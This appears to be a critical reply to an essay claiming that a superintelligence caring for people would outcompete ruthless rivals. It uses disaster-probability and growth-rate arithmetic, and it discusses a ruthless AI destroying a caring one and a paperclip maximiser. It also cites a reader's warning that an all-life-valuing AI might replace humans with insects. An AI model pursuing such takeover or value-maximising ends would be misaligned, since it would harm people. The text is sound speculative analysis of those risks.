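Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster that destroys all digital systems but spares people, who then restart the caring system from an archive. The chance of at least one such disaster is about 1% over a century and 63% over 10,000 years, so the essay is right that a longer view can make people more valuable to a superintelligence. But if a machine buried on the Moon could restart the system with fewer resources than supporting people takes, a rival that used one would have the same protection and more resources left over. By the essay's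 reasoning, the rival would be likely to win.

The caring system would also have to last long enough to benefit. The essay concedes that ruthless systems may do better over periods of about ten years. If the two systems started from the same size, and the ruthless one grew by 50% a year and the caring one by 40%, the ruthless one would be twice as large after a decade. It might then be strong enough to destroy the caring system before caring had brought the expected benefit.

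In any case, long-term thinking doesn't lead to love. In Blume and Easley's markets, patience helps a trader whatever it wants to buy, and a paperclip maximiser can be as patient as an AI that loves all life. Love for all life might not help people much either. One reader of the essay warned that a superintelligence that cared equally about every individual might replace people with insects, because it could support far more of them.

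Caring about people could still last without being an advantage if it took very few resources. Another reader suggested that a superintelligence might need only a tiny share of its resources to let existing minds live as they choose, though it would also have to be able to defend those minds with few resources.
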